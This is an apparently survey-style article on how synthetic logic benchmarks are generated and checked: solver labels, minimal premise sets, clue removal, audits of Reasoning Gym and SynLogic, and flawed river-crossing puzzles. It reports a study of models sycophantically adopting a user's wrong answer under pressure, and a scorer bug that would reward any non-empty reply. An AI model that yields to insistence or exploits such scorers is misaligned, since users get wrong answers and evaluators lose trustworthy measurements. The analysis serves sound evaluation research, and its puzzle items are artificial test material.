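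In the puzzle about Sawyer the dancer, suppose the question is whether he practises waltz. The premises imply that he has good dance skills, and that anyone who either practises waltz or masters tango, but not both, has them. Sawyer could practise waltz and not master tango, or he could do neither. Both situations are consistent with every premise, so the answer is "uncertain".

Programs that look for situations that fit the premises often try situations with one individual, then two, then three. This fails if the premises fit only situations with infinitely many individuals. Suppose that for every person there is someone taller, that nobody is taller than themselves, and that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. These premises do not contradict each other, but no finite group of people satisfies them.

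A prover can sometimes show that premises are consistent without building a situation. If it applies all its rules until nothing new appears and has not derived a contradiction, the premises are consistent. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) uses the prover Vampire this way on sets of 15 to 30 sentences from restricted parts of English. The datasets typically have 60,000 training examples and 8,000 test examples, and Vampire finished on all of them. A generator can therefore avoid much of the problem by limiting the language of its premises.

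Qi and colleagues use the prover Prover9 for all three labels in ProverGen. To make extra training questions with the answer "uncertain", they replace the conclusion of a finished problem with a random fact. Their paper does not describe a search for counterexamples or a rule for timeouts, although Prover9's companion program, Mace4, searches for finite counterexamples. This is probably not a serious problem for their benchmark, because the premises in the published examples give properties to a few named individuals and do not relate them to each other. Such questions reduce to a finite check, so a solver could confirm every "uncertain" label.

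Timeouts matter more when the premises are complicated. *Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Temporal Order based on Japanese CCG* (2022) describes a program that answers "yes" if Vampire proves a statement, "no" if it proves the negation, and "unknown" otherwise, with a limit of 300 seconds. The researchers found that negating a statement made its formula more complex and the proof slower, so a "no" was more likely than a "yes" to time out and become "unknown". They reduced the problem by swapping the Japanese words for "before" and "after" in the statement instead of negating the whole formula.

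That program was answering questions, so a wrong "unknown" would only have lowered its score. In a generator, the stored answer would be wrong. After a timeout, the generator should therefore try again with more time or a different prover, or discard the question. Discarding avoids wrong labels, but it removes the questions that are hardest for the prover.

### Open and closed worlds

Suppose the premises are "Erin is kind" and "Anyone who is kind and not rough is happy". The open-world and closed-world conventions from the first section then give these labels:

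| Statement | Open world | Closed world |
|---|---|---|
| Erin is kind | true | true |
| Erin is rough | uncertain | false |
| Erin is happy | uncertain | true |

In an open world, Erin may or may not be rough, so the rule about happiness may or may not apply to her. In a closed world, nothing proves that she is rough, so the solver treats "not rough" as true and concludes that she is happy. This treatment of "not" is called negation as failure. RuleTaker's labels use it, as *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (2022) explains. ProofWriter has both open-world and closed-world versions, according to the survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). Canoğlu and Qara treat FOLIO, ProofWriter and ProverQA as open-world sets with three labels, and PrOntoQA as a closed-world set with two.

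In a closed world, unlike an open one, an added premise can invalidate a proof. For example, adding "Erin is rough" changes "Erin is happy" from true to false. A generator that adds distractors to closed-world questions therefore has to recompute the answers, even when the original answer was "true".

Closed-world premises can also fail to settle the answer if their negations form a circle. Suppose the rules are "if Erin is not rough, she is kind" and "if Erin is not kind, she is rough", with no other facts. She could be kind and not rough, or rough and not kind, and the rules don't favor either. RuleTaker's generator is designed to avoid this by producing *stratified* rules, which can be arranged in layers so that each "not" refers only to facts already settled in lower layers.

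A prompt can make the convention clear by defining the labels. For example, the prompt for a logic task by Sileo and colleagues defines the answer as "entailment" if the premises entail the statement, "contradiction" if they contradict it, and "neutral" if they do neither.

### Checking replies when many are correct

When a question has many correct answers, a generator can store a program that checks replies. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) does this for induction, the task of finding a rule that explains a set of examples. The examples are trains that travel east or west, with cars that have properties such as colour and length. The model has to write a rule in Prolog, a logic programming language, that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones.

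The generator works as follows:

1. It creates a hidden rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a long car". It samples most rules at random, but from level 6 of 20 a language model writes 30% of them.
2. It samples a train and works out whether the hidden rule makes it eastbound.
3. It keeps the train if it still needs one with that direction, and repeats until it has equal numbers of each.
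4. It writes the prompt and a validation program that contains the trains and their directions.

The scorer runs the model's rule on every train. The reply gets full credit if the rule proves that every eastbound train is eastbound and does not prove that any westbound train is eastbound. This is a closed-world test because the rule doesn't have to prove that the other trains are westbound. A separate partial score is the share of trains the rule classifies correctly, so a rule that is right about 24 of 32 trains scores 0.75 but does not solve the task.

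At the easiest level there are only two trains, and they differ only in the property that the hidden rule uses. If each has a single red car and only one of those cars is long, "has a long car" and "has a car that is long and red" both get full credit. The score therefore measures whether a rule fits the examples, not whether the model found the hidden rule. Taken literally, the scoring formula would even accept a reply that lists the eastbound trains by name, which involves no induction.

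The benchmark built with this method, SLR-Bench, has about 19,000 tasks, with 50 test tasks at each level. The number of trains rises from 2 to 32, and the length of the hidden rule from one condition to five. Helff and colleagues tested models that are now old, with these results:

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Valid Prolog rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99% | 93% | 74% | 45% | 80% |
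| o1 | 92% | 89% | 41% | 15% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 29% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training on SLR tasks | 96% | 56% | 20% | 5% | 100% |

Helff and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is logic, not syntax. This is clearly true for GPT-4o, which always wrote valid rules but solved only 31% of the tasks. The conclusion does not fit o3, which gave a valid rule for 80% of the tasks and solved about 78%. Since only a valid rule can solve a task, nearly all of o3's valid rules were correct. Most of its failures came from invalid or missing replies, which the researchers link to very long outputs.

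## What is a minimal premise set, and how is one computed?

A solver that can confirm an answer can also identify which premises the answer depends on. The program removes a premise and uses the solver to check whether the remaining premises still determine the answer.

### Minimal and smallest sets

A set of premises S is a *minimal premise set* for a statement q if S entails q and no smaller set inside S does. It is a *smallest premise set* if, in addition, no set of the available premises with fewer members entails q. Suppose the available premises are:

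1. a
2. if a then b
3. if b then c
4. if a then c

Both {1, 4} and {1, 2, 3} are minimal premise sets for c, because neither entails c if any premise is removed. Only {1, 4} has the fewest premises possible. If a question includes only the premises of a minimal set, removing any of them changes the answer from "true" to "uncertain", so generators can easily make paired questions this way.

S entails q exactly when S and "not q" are unsatisfiable together, so finding the premises needed to prove q is the same problem as finding the formulas needed to produce a contradiction. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) defines a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) as a set of clauses that is unsatisfiable but becomes satisfiable if any one clause is removed. If a MUS contains "not q", the rest of it is a minimal premise set for q.

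*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) computes explanations in this way. It adds the negation of the statement to a knowledge base, runs a MUS solver and removes the negation from the result. MUS solvers distinguish hard formulas, which they must keep, from soft ones, which they may drop. In the house puzzle, the six clues are soft and "not q" is hard. The rule that each name, drink and hobby belongs to exactly one house is also hard, so it doesn't count towards the size of a premise set. The premises must also be consistent, because otherwise the solver could return a few clues that contradict each other and have nothing to do with q.

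### The deletion algorithm

The simplest way to find a minimal premise set starts with a list of premises that entails q:

1. Take the next premise p, and ask the solver whether the list without p still entails q.
2. If it does, delete p. If it doesn't, keep p.
3. Stop when every premise has had one turn.

One pass through the premises is enough, because a premise that was necessary when the program tested it remains necessary as the list gets shorter. Suppose the program kept p when the list was L. Then there is a situation in which q is false but every premise in L other than p is true. Every premise in the final list L′ was already in L, so in that situation every premise in L′ other than p is also true. L′ without p therefore doesn't entail q, and p has to stay. For n premises, the algorithm needs only n tests.

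The same argument applies to puzzles. If removing a clue from a long list allows a second solution, removing it from a shorter version of the list allows that solution too.

The argument does not work in a closed world, where a missing premise can make new conclusions provable. Suppose the premises are "Erin is kind", "Anyone who is kind and not rough is happy", "Anyone who is not calm is rough" and "Erin is calm". Together they imply that Erin is happy. A program that starts with the last premise has to keep it, because without it Erin counts as not calm, which makes her rough, and the rule about happiness does not apply. It can then delete the premise about people who are not calm. Now nothing could make Erin rough, so "Erin is calm" is no longer needed, but the program has already checked that premise and kept it.

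If a prover times out in step 1, the program can safely keep p, but the final set may then contain an unnecessary premise.

The order of the tests determines which minimal set the deletion algorithm finds. In the example with a, b and c, a program that starts with premise 1 ends with {1, 4}, and one that starts with premise 4 ends with {1, 2, 3}. The algorithm guarantees a minimal set, but not a smallest one.

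### Nine questions about one puzzle

The six clues of the three-house puzzle form a minimal clue list. Removing any one of clues 1, 2, 3 and 5 leaves two solutions, removing clue 6 leaves three, and removing clue 4 leaves twelve. Clue 4 is the only link between the hobbies and the rest of the grid, so without it, each of the three possible arrangements of names and drinks can be combined with any of four arrangements of hobbies.

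Although the whole grid needs all six clues, no single cell does. These are the minimal premise sets for each cell:

| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Peter: {1, 2, 4} | Arnold: {1, 2, 4, 6} or {1, 4, 5, 6} | Eric: {2, 4, 6} |
| Drink | tea: {1, 4, 5} | water: {1, 4, 5, 6} | milk: {4, 6} |
| Hobby | gardening: {3, 4, 6} | cooking: {4, 6} | photography: {3, 4, 6} |

Answering the question "Which hobby is in house 2?" requires only clues 4 and 6. The search for a second solution showed that these two clues put the cook in house 2 and the milk in house 3.

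"Who lives in house 2?" has two minimal premise sets. Clue 1 rules out house 1 for Arnold. The milk is in house 3, as before, so he can be ruled out of that house using either clue 2, which assigns the milk to Eric, or clue 5, which assigns water to Arnold. Arnold must therefore live in house 2, and each minimal premise set contains clue 2 or clue 5, but not both.

A puzzle with a minimal clue list can therefore still have questions with several minimal premise sets. If a benchmark asks which clues settle the answer and stores only {1, 2, 4, 6}, its scorer will reject the equally correct {1, 4, 5, 6}. The prompt for a premise-selection task in *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025) states that every valid hypothesis has exactly one minimal set of premises because the knowledge base is non-redundant. This may well be true of the statements in that benchmark,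 but it isn't true in general. The six clues here are also non-redundant, since none follows from the other five, yet this question has at least two minimal premise sets.

A generator can test whether a question has only one minimal premise set. In a task by Sileo and colleagues, the model must find the premises that a conclusion needs, and their program systematically removes premises to identify the ones that are individually necessary. A premise is individually necessary if the full list without it no longer entails the conclusion, so it belongs to every minimal premise set. If the necessary premises entail the conclusion by themselves, they are the only minimal premise set, and the generator can safely store it. Checking for uniqueness this way takes one more test than the deletion algorithm. For "Arnold lives in house 2", the necessary clues are 1, 4 and 6, but they don't entail the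 conclusion by themselves, because Arnold could still live in house 3.

When there are several minimal sets, the scorer can use a solver to check the reply. The scorer tests whether the chosen premises entail the answer, and then whether they still do without each premise in turn, so a reply with four premises takes five tests.

### How puzzle generators remove clues

Lin and colleagues describe a version of the deletion algorithm for ZebraLogic. Their program starts with every true clue, picks one at random and removes it if a SAT solver finds that the rest still determine the grid. It repeats this until no more clues can be removed.

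The pseudocode in their paper, however, has a "break", an instruction to leave the loop, directly after a successful removal. A program that followed it literally would remove one clue and stop. The three-house puzzle would keep 107 of its 108 true clues, including at least eight that state the content of a cell. If no clue could be removed, the program would run forever. Deleting the "break" wouldn't be enough, because the loop would then run until the list was empty, which never happens. The program has to record which clues it has already tried.

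The mistake is probably only in the printed pseudocode. The released puzzles average 10.4 clues, far fewer than the pseudocode would leave, and the three-house puzzle is minimal.

Lin and colleagues also use the order of removal to control difficulty. Their program is more likely to pick simple types of clue, such as those that place a value in a house, so it tends to remove these early. In the three-house puzzle, it removed all nine of them and kept three clues that only rule out a house.

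*The Bicameral Model* (Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu, 2026) generates logic puzzles to train a pair of connected language models, one of which can use the solver Z3. The generator adds true clues one at a time until Z3 confirms that there is only one solution. It then tries to remove clues that later ones have made redundant, starting again from the first clue after each successful removal.

These restarts don't change the result, since a clue that had to stay in a longer list also has to stay after other clues are removed. They can, however, add many tests. Suppose a list has 20 clues and only the last ten can be removed. A single pass takes 20 tests. With restarts, the program tests the first ten clues before every removal and again at the end, which brings the total to 120 tests.

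Flamant and colleagues call their puzzles "locally minimal in clue count", which is a good description because a different selection of clues might be shorter. For the three-house grid, four clues are enough:

- Peter lives directly left of the water drinker.
- The water drinker lives directly left of the photographer.
- The tea drinker lives directly left of the cook.
- The cook lives directly left of Eric.

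The first two clues put Peter, the water and the photographer in houses 1, 2 and 3. The last two put the tea, the cook and Eric in houses 1, 2 and 3, which leaves only one place for each remaining value. ZebraLogic's six clues are also minimal, because removing any one of them would allow more than one solution, even though a shorter list of clues determines the same grid.

### Finding a smallest set

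To show that a set is a smallest one, a program has to rule out every set with fewer premises, including sets that have little in common with it. This is easy for "Arnold lives in house 2", because there are only 20 ways to choose three of the six clues, and none of these sets proves it. Sets of one or two clues don't need separate testing, because each is part of a set of three. But with 32 clues and a smallest set of 16, the program would have to test about 566 million sets of 15.

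A better method uses *correction sets*. A correction set for a conclusion is a set of premises whose removal breaks the entailment. Any set of premises that entails the conclusion must contain at least one member of every correction set. If it contained no member of some correction set, it would include only premises that remain after that correction set is removed, and those don't entail the conclusion. A set that contains at least one member of every set in a collection is a *hitting set* of that collection.

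The minimal correction sets for "Arnold lives in house 2" are {1}, {4}, {6} and {2, 5}. A hitting set must contain 1, 4 and 6, plus either 2 or 5, so the minimal ones are the two minimal premise sets in the table. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* states the general rule that the minimal unsatisfiable subsets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of all the minimal correction sets.

A program can often find a smallest set without knowing all the correction sets. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* adapts an algorithm from 2015 by Ignatiev and colleagues that finds them as it goes along. In each round, the program computes a hitting set, with as few members as possible, of the correction sets that it knows, and tests whether this candidate entails the conclusion. If it doesn't, the program can find another correction set by adding clues to the candidate for as long as they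 are jointly compatible with "Arnold does not live in house 2". The clues that it has to leave out form a new correction set. If it tries the clues in order, the search goes as follows:

| Round | Candidate | Settles the question? | New correction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no clues | no | {6} |
| 2 | {6} | no | {4} |
| 3 | {4, 6} | no | {2, 5} |
| 4 | {2, 4, 6} | no | {1} |
| 5 | {1, 2, 4, 6} | yes | |

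The candidate in round 5 is a smallest premise set. No two of the four correction sets share a clue, so any set that settles the question needs at least four clues.

This is harder than deletion, which takes one test per premise. Finding a smallest hitting set is itself NP-hard, and the program has to solve a new instance in every round. The number of rounds can also grow exponentially with the number of premises.

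### How many minimal sets there can be

There may be too many minimal premise sets to store, although storing them all would make scoring simple. If a proof has ten steps and the premises offer two independent ways to justify each step, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal premise sets. Other structures can have even more. Suppose no two of 20 guests shared a chair, but each guest says "I sat on one of the nine chairs". Any ten of these statements contradict each other, but no nine do, so the 20 statements have 184,756 minimal unsatisfiable subsets, one for each way to choose ten guests.

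*Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) compares programs that try to list every minimal unsatisfiable subset. CAMUS finds every minimal correction set before it computes the hitting sets, so it may run for a long time before it produces any results. DAA can produce results earlier because it works with the correction sets it has found so far, but it still has to compute minimal hitting sets, and there is no guarantee of how quickly new results will appear.

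### Selecting the premises of a theorem

Quesnel and Sileo use minimal premise sets to test whether a model can find the relevant statements in a list. They start with a theorem that the prover E has derived from mathematical axioms. A program traces the derivation back a chosen number of steps and collects the statements there, which are enough to prove the theorem. It then removes superfluous statements, using the prover Vampire to test each removal. It adds two to eight distractors from the same field of mathematics, then shuffles and numbers the list. The model has to reply with the numbers of the statements in the minimal set. The prompt also includes the relevant axioms as background, but the model may not use them in the proof.

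They tested three sizes of GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. The full benchmark has 3,000 problems and includes the entailment and proof-reconstruction tasks described earlier. Average scores across all three tasks were:

| Difficulty | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 72% | 65% |
| Medium | 68% | 48% | 38% |
| Hard | 54% | 37% | 29% |
| Very hard | 44% | 41% | 35% |

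Quesnel and Sileo report separate scores for premise selection only in a chart. These scores fell as the problems got harder, but less than those for proof reconstruction, which pulls the averages down. The models they tested are now old, and low reasoning effort probably made them look weaker than they were.

The prompt uses "minimal subset" in one place and "smallest set" in another. Removing superfluous statements guarantees only a minimal set, so a model could follow the prompt by finding a smaller one, and its answer would not match the stored one. The distractors can create the same problem, because they come from the same field as the theorem and one of them could well allow a second proof. The paper doesn't describe a test for this.

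The example prompt in the paper shows how easily an answer can fail to be minimal. The theorem concerns inductive classes, which are infinite. It states that an inductive class can't lie inside the complement of a class that contains everything. The expected answer is statements 1, 3 and 7, but 1 and 3 are enough:

- By statement 1, if a class contains everything, its complement lies inside every class, including the empty one.
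- By statement 3, no inductive class lies inside a class that lies inside the empty one.

The printed list also ends at statement 4. Two needed statements and two distractors would make a normal easy problem, so the 7 is probably a mistake in the paper rather than a generator error.

### Listing every minimal proof

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to find every proof, whereas most benchmarks give full credit for one. In one example, Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort. The PIN and fingerprint routes each use three premises, one of which they share, and the escort route uses two. The model has to find all three premise sets.

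The generator builds proofs backwards from the conclusion, using the same seven argument forms as JustLogic. After finishing one chain, it returns to an intermediate conclusion and builds another argument for it. Every new premise gets fresh letters unless the program shares it between proofs, so that unrelated proofs can't combine into one that the program didn't build. A language model then gives the letters meanings and writes the text.

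The benchmark has 900 questions with between 2 and 19 minimal proofs each, and the proofs average about six steps. To grade a reply, a language model translates each step into a formula and the prover Prover9 checks it. This procedure agreed with human experts on 95% of proofs. These are some of the results:

| Model | Questions with at least one valid proof | Share of minimal proofs found |
|---|---|---|
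| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 96% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with thinking | 88% | 40% |
| o3 | 58% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 6% |

Even the best model missed two out of five proofs, and it missed over half on questions with eight or more proofs. Wu and colleagues conclude that models settle on a few routes and don't explore the rest. The prompt asked for as many independent solutions as possible, so models stopping after their first proof doesn't fully explain the gap. Still, a single proof is enough for most purposes, and listing every alternative is a different skill from reasoning correctly.

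The claim that the list of proofs is complete depends on the fresh letters. Prover9 checks that every step is valid, that the conclusion follows and that the premises don't contradict each other, but it doesn't check for missing proofs. If the language model gave two different letters the same meaning, for instance, that could create a proof missing from the stored list. Enumerating the minimal premise sets of the final formulas would catch this, and should often be feasible with at most 19 known proofs per question.

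### Counting the clues that refute a wrong answer

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* studies when a model gives in to a user who insists on a wrong answer. It measures how hard each wrong answer is to check by the smallest number of clues that together contradict it, which is the size of a smallest premise set for the answer's negation.

The number of clues needed depends on the claim as well as the puzzle. In the three-house puzzle, the right answer to "Who lives in house 2?" is Arnold. If a user insists on Eric, two clues are enough to refute the claim, because Eric drinks the milk and the milk is not in house 2. Refuting Peter takes three clues. If Peter lived in house 2, Arnold would live in house 3 by clue 1, leaving house 1 for Eric and his milk. But the milk can't be in house 1, because clue 4 says someone lives to the left of it.

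The researchers generated 12 puzzles and asked two questions about each. In the "shallow" question, a single clue refutes the wrong answer. In the "deep" question, refuting the wrong answer takes 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues, with three puzzles at each level. The puzzle text is the same for both questions.

For each number, a set of that many clues refutes the claim, which shows that the number is high enough. To show that no smaller set works, a program tested all of them wherever it could. For example, in one puzzle with five clues, clues 1, 3, 4 and 5 refute the claim that the Dane owns the dog, and none of the ten possible sets of three clues does. For questions that need 12 clues, the program tested up to 11.6 million sets each. Questions that need 16 had too many sets to test, so the proof instead shows that no smaller set can hit every correction set. A second solver independently found the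 same numbers.

In the experiment, the model first answers the question without pressure. The user then pushes the wrong answer three times. The researchers count how often the model endorses the wrong answer in its last reply, excluding conversations where it did so at the start. With reasoning switched off, eight models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations about shallow questions and 29.7% of those about deep ones. When refuting the wrong answer took 12 or 16 clues, they adopted it in 48.0% of conversations.

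Every model gave in more often on the deep questions, but the increase began at different numbers of clues. GLM-5.2's rate rose from 13.2% at four clues to 66.7% at eight. Claude Sonnet 5's rate stayed near zero up to eight clues, then rose to 29.7% at twelve.

The puzzles grow from three houses to seven as the required number of clues rises, so some of the increase could come from their size. Comparing two questions about the same puzzle avoids this problem, but the deep question is also harder to answer. That difficulty seems to explain most of the effect. Models gave in 3.5% of the time on deep questions they could reliably solve without pressure, compared with 35.5% on questions they couldn't solve, so they mostly weren't abandoning answers they could reliably get right.

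The researchers also tested two of the models at maximum reasoning effort, and neither adopted a wrong answer to a deep question in any conversation. Without reasoning, the rates had been 19.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement is smaller than it looks, because some of its replies, mostly on the largest problems, exceeded the 64,000-token limit and were left out of the results. Among conversations with results in both settings, its rate fell by 7.8 percentage points.

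## What do the checks guarantee, and where do errors still get in?

A solver's verdict is about formulas, so it guarantees something about an English question only under certain conditions. The stored answer is the only correct one if:

1. the symbolic form has the same meaning as the text;
2. the solver is sound, meaning that it never returns a wrong verdict, and the generator has used it to test for a unique answer; and
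3. the scorer accepts the stored answer and rejects every other one.

If one of these conditions fails, the benchmark may mark a correct reply wrong or a wrong reply right, and the solver's output will not show the error.

Established solvers are rarely the source of errors. Many people use them, researchers can compare one with another, and when a problem has no solution, a SAT solver can output a proof of this that a much simpler program can check. However, many generators instead compute the answer with their developers' own code, which far fewer people have tested.

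### An audit of two collections

In August 2026, Sileo and colleagues published an audit of Reasoning Gym and SynLogic, using a method they had developed on their own collection, Reasoning Core. GPT-5.5 and later GPT-5.6 read the source code, sample questions, stored answers and scorers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered sample questions with reasoning switched off, from only the two easiest levels, where errors are easier to spot. Whenever a reply received less than full credit, Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7 reviewed the case, and then a person reviewed it. The researchers never accepted a model's opinion as proof of a defect. They reproduced each confirmed failure by hand, reduced it to a minimal example and wrote a test for it.

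Only reading the code would reveal a scorer that is too generous. Answering questions can't reveal it, because replies with full credit did not lead to a review.

The researchers confirmed serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine SynLogic generators:

| Type of defect | Reasoning Gym | SynLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer is wrong or doesn't follow from the question | 8 | 7 |
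| Scorer or answer check fails | 4 | 0 |
| Stored list of answers is incomplete | 0 | 1 |
| Printed question differs from the one the program solved | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 9 |

These figures count generators, not questions. Some defects spoil most of a generator's questions, while others spoil only a few. In SynLogic's scheduling task, for example, the defect appears only when the program includes a special time-zone rule.

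The auditors were not neutral, because they make a rival collection. They had repeatedly corrected their own collection with the same method before they audited the other two, and they knew whose code they were reading. They say the results do not rank the collections by quality. But they link each defect to the code that causes it, so anyone can check their findings. It is harder to know how many defects they missed. They also counted only defects that affect the default settings, so the counts of 13 and nine are best read as minimums.

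### Stored answers that are wrong

In a futoshiki puzzle, the player fills a square grid so that each number appears once in every row and column. Inequality signs between some neighbouring cells show which number is larger. SynLogic's generator fills the grid first, which should make it easy to print only true signs, but it picks each sign at random, regardless of the numbers. For neighbouring cells containing 3 and 1, it is as likely to print "3 < 1" as "3 > 1".

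Neighbouring cells always contain different numbers, so each sign is right with probability 1/2. By default there are four signs, and the stored grid satisfies all of them with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. The other 15 out of 16 stored grids break the puzzle's constraints. A few lines of code comparing the grid with the signs would have caught this without a solver.

Reasoning Gym's syllogism task has a subtler defect. Consider this argument:

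- All cats are animals.
- All dogs are animals.
- Therefore, all cats are dogs.

Traditional logic rules out such arguments by checking which terms are *distributed*. A statement distributes a term if it covers every member of the group that the term names. "All cats are animals" covers every cat but not every animal. At least one premise must distribute the middle term, the one the premises share, because otherwise the premises could be about different members of that group. Here the middle term is "animals", and neither premise distributes it. Traditional logic also requires any term distributed in the conclusion to be distributed in the premises.

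The generator checks the terms of the conclusion but omits the rule about the middle term. The argument about cats passes, because "cats" is distributed in both the conclusion and the first premise, so the program would label it valid. Searching for a counterexample would have been safer. Three terms allow 2³ = 8 kinds of individual, such as a cat that is an animal but not a dog. Each kind may or may not exist, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible situations, and a program can try them all. A situation with one cat and one dog, both animals, refutes the argument.

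A program can also miss part of the answer even when everything it reports is correct. SynLogic's minesweeper task asks for every hidden cell that must contain a mine. The program uses only the simplest deduction: if a numbered cell has as many hidden neighbours as mines left to find, all of those neighbours are mines. It misses mines that a player can find only by combining several numbers. A model that finds them gives a more complete answer, which doesn't match the stored one.

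Chen and colleagues checked JustLogic's stored answers more thoroughly, using the truth-table audit mentioned earlier. Every released question includes its full proof, so their program could read the proofs and work out the answers without relying on the generator. In all 7,000 questions, the premises match those in the proof, do not contradict each other and entail the proof's conclusion. Every "true" question needs all of its premises, so they form a minimal premise set. The stored answer agreed with the truth table for 6,972 questions, or 99.6%.

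The "true" and "false" labels should all be right because the premises always entail the conclusion, so the 28 mismatches are probably all among the "uncertain" questions. If so, a little over 1% of the "uncertain" labels are wrong, which could happen if the queried sentence appears in the argument. The audit worked on formulas, so it could not test whether the templates express them correctly or detect artefacts, which are strong in JustLogic.

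### Scorers that are too generous or too strict

One Reasoning Gym task, game_of_life_halting, is about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The stored answer is the text "True" or "False". The scorer converts both this text and the model's reply with Python's "bool" function, which returns True for any non-empty text, even "False". The scorer therefore gives full credit for any non-empty reply, so training on this task would reward a model for wrong answers as much as for right ones.

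In another task, boxnet, the model plans how several robots should move boxes. The prompt calls for efficient plans in which the robots don't get in each other's way, but the scorer skips invalid actions and doesn't check for conflicts or efficiency.

A scorer can also be too strict if it accepts only one of several correct answers. Sileo and colleagues list tasks that store a single valid answer, although nothing in the generator shows that it is the only one:

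| Collection | Tasks whose stored answer may not be unique |
|---|---|
| SynLogic | arrow_maze, campsite, kukurasu, math_path, norinori, number_wall, numbrix, skyscraper_puzzle, survo, wordscapes |
| Reasoning Gym | survo, codeio, needle_haystack, sentence_reordering, letter_jumble, caesar_cipher |

They did not count these as defects, because a scorer could test each reply against the constraints and accept any valid one. This generally works for the SynLogic tasks, but Reasoning Gym's scorers reject valid alternatives. For survo, a number puzzle, the scorer compares the reply with the stored grid cell by cell. For codeio, the scorer never runs the input that the model proposes.

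Many of these questions may well have only one answer. In caesar_cipher, the program shifts every letter by a hidden number of places. Any shift could technically be the right one, but usually only one gives readable English. For the grid puzzles, a search for a second solution would show whether the answer is unique.

### River-crossing puzzles that nobody could solve

Even a correct scorer produces meaningless results if no reply can be right. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely reported study from Apple, gave reasoning models four types of puzzle and increased the size until the models failed. In one type, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds k people and can't travel empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is also there. The study set k to 2 for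 two or three pairs and to 3 for more. A simulator checked every move. Accuracy fell to almost zero as N grew, and the researchers took this and similar results on the other puzzles as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with a three-seat boat and six or more pairs. The comment cites a proof from *River Crossing Problems* (2018) about the similar puzzle of missionaries and cannibals, in which the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries where there are any missionaries. *River Crossing Problems* shows how such a proof works for four of each and a two-seat boat. There are only 26 permitted states, each of which includes the boat's position. Permitted crossings connect 22 of them into two groups of 11, and the other four are isolated. The start is in one group and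 the finish is in the other, so no sequence of permitted crossings connects them.

The result also applies to Apple's puzzle about actors and agents. Wherever an agent is present, every actor there must have their own agent with them, so the actors can't outnumber the agents. Any solution of Apple's puzzle therefore becomes a solution of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle when agents are replaced with missionaries and actors with cannibals, so Apple's puzzle is unsolvable whenever the other is.

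Apple's simulator was right to reject every plan for these puzzles, but no reply could earn credit, not even a statement that the task was impossible. Lawsen also claims that models received zeros for correctly recognising this, but presents no replies as evidence. Lawsen notes that in Blocks World, another of the puzzles, models are told to find the shortest sequence of moves, while the simulator accepts any valid sequence, so a model that follows the instructions works on a harder problem than the one being scored.

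In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs, which had no solution. They describe the problem indirectly, saying that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size because a four-seat boat is needed. They add that their conclusion still holds because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and a three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. This is a fair but limited defence, since the unsolvable puzzles explain only the failures at six pairs and above.

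*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution. The model had little trouble with two or four seats, even with 100 pairs in the four-seat version, but it struggled with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat. The comparison with Apple's study is rough, because the models differ and all of them are now old. The results do show that N, the number of pairs, is a poor measure of difficulty. With four seats, one pair can take the others across one pair at a time, returning together after each trip until everyone is across. This keeps every actor with their own agent, and 100 pairs need 99 trips across and 98 back. With three seats, there are far fewer ways to cross safely.

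Checking for a solution would have taken almost no time. With six pairs, there are 12 people and a boat, each on one of two banks, so a program has at most 2¹³ = 8,192 positions to search. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) describes such a check for its own river-crossing puzzles and reports the same limits of three pairs for a two-seat boat and five pairs for a three-seat boat.

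### Text and formulas with different meanings

SynLogic's web_of_lies puzzles are about people who either lie or tell the truth. One possible statement is "at least one person tells the truth". To negate it, the program prints "at least one person lies". With two people, the possibilities are:

| Statement | Both truthful | One truthful, one lying | Both lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one person tells the truth | true | true | false |
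| At least one person lies (printed) | false | true | true |
| Everyone lies (correct negation) | false | false | true |

If one person is truthful and the other lies, both the original statement and its supposed negation are true. The program computes the answer from the correct negation, so it rules out a case that a reader has to consider. The defect occurs only in an extended mode that is off by default, so it isn't one of the nine.

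Mathematical notation can cause the same problem. Reasoning Gym's power_function task prints negative numbers without brackets, so the square of −2 appears as −2², which by convention equals −4 instead of 4. SynLogic evaluates repeated powers from the left, so it would compute 2 ** 3 ** 2 as 8² = 64, although the usual convention gives 2⁹ = 512.

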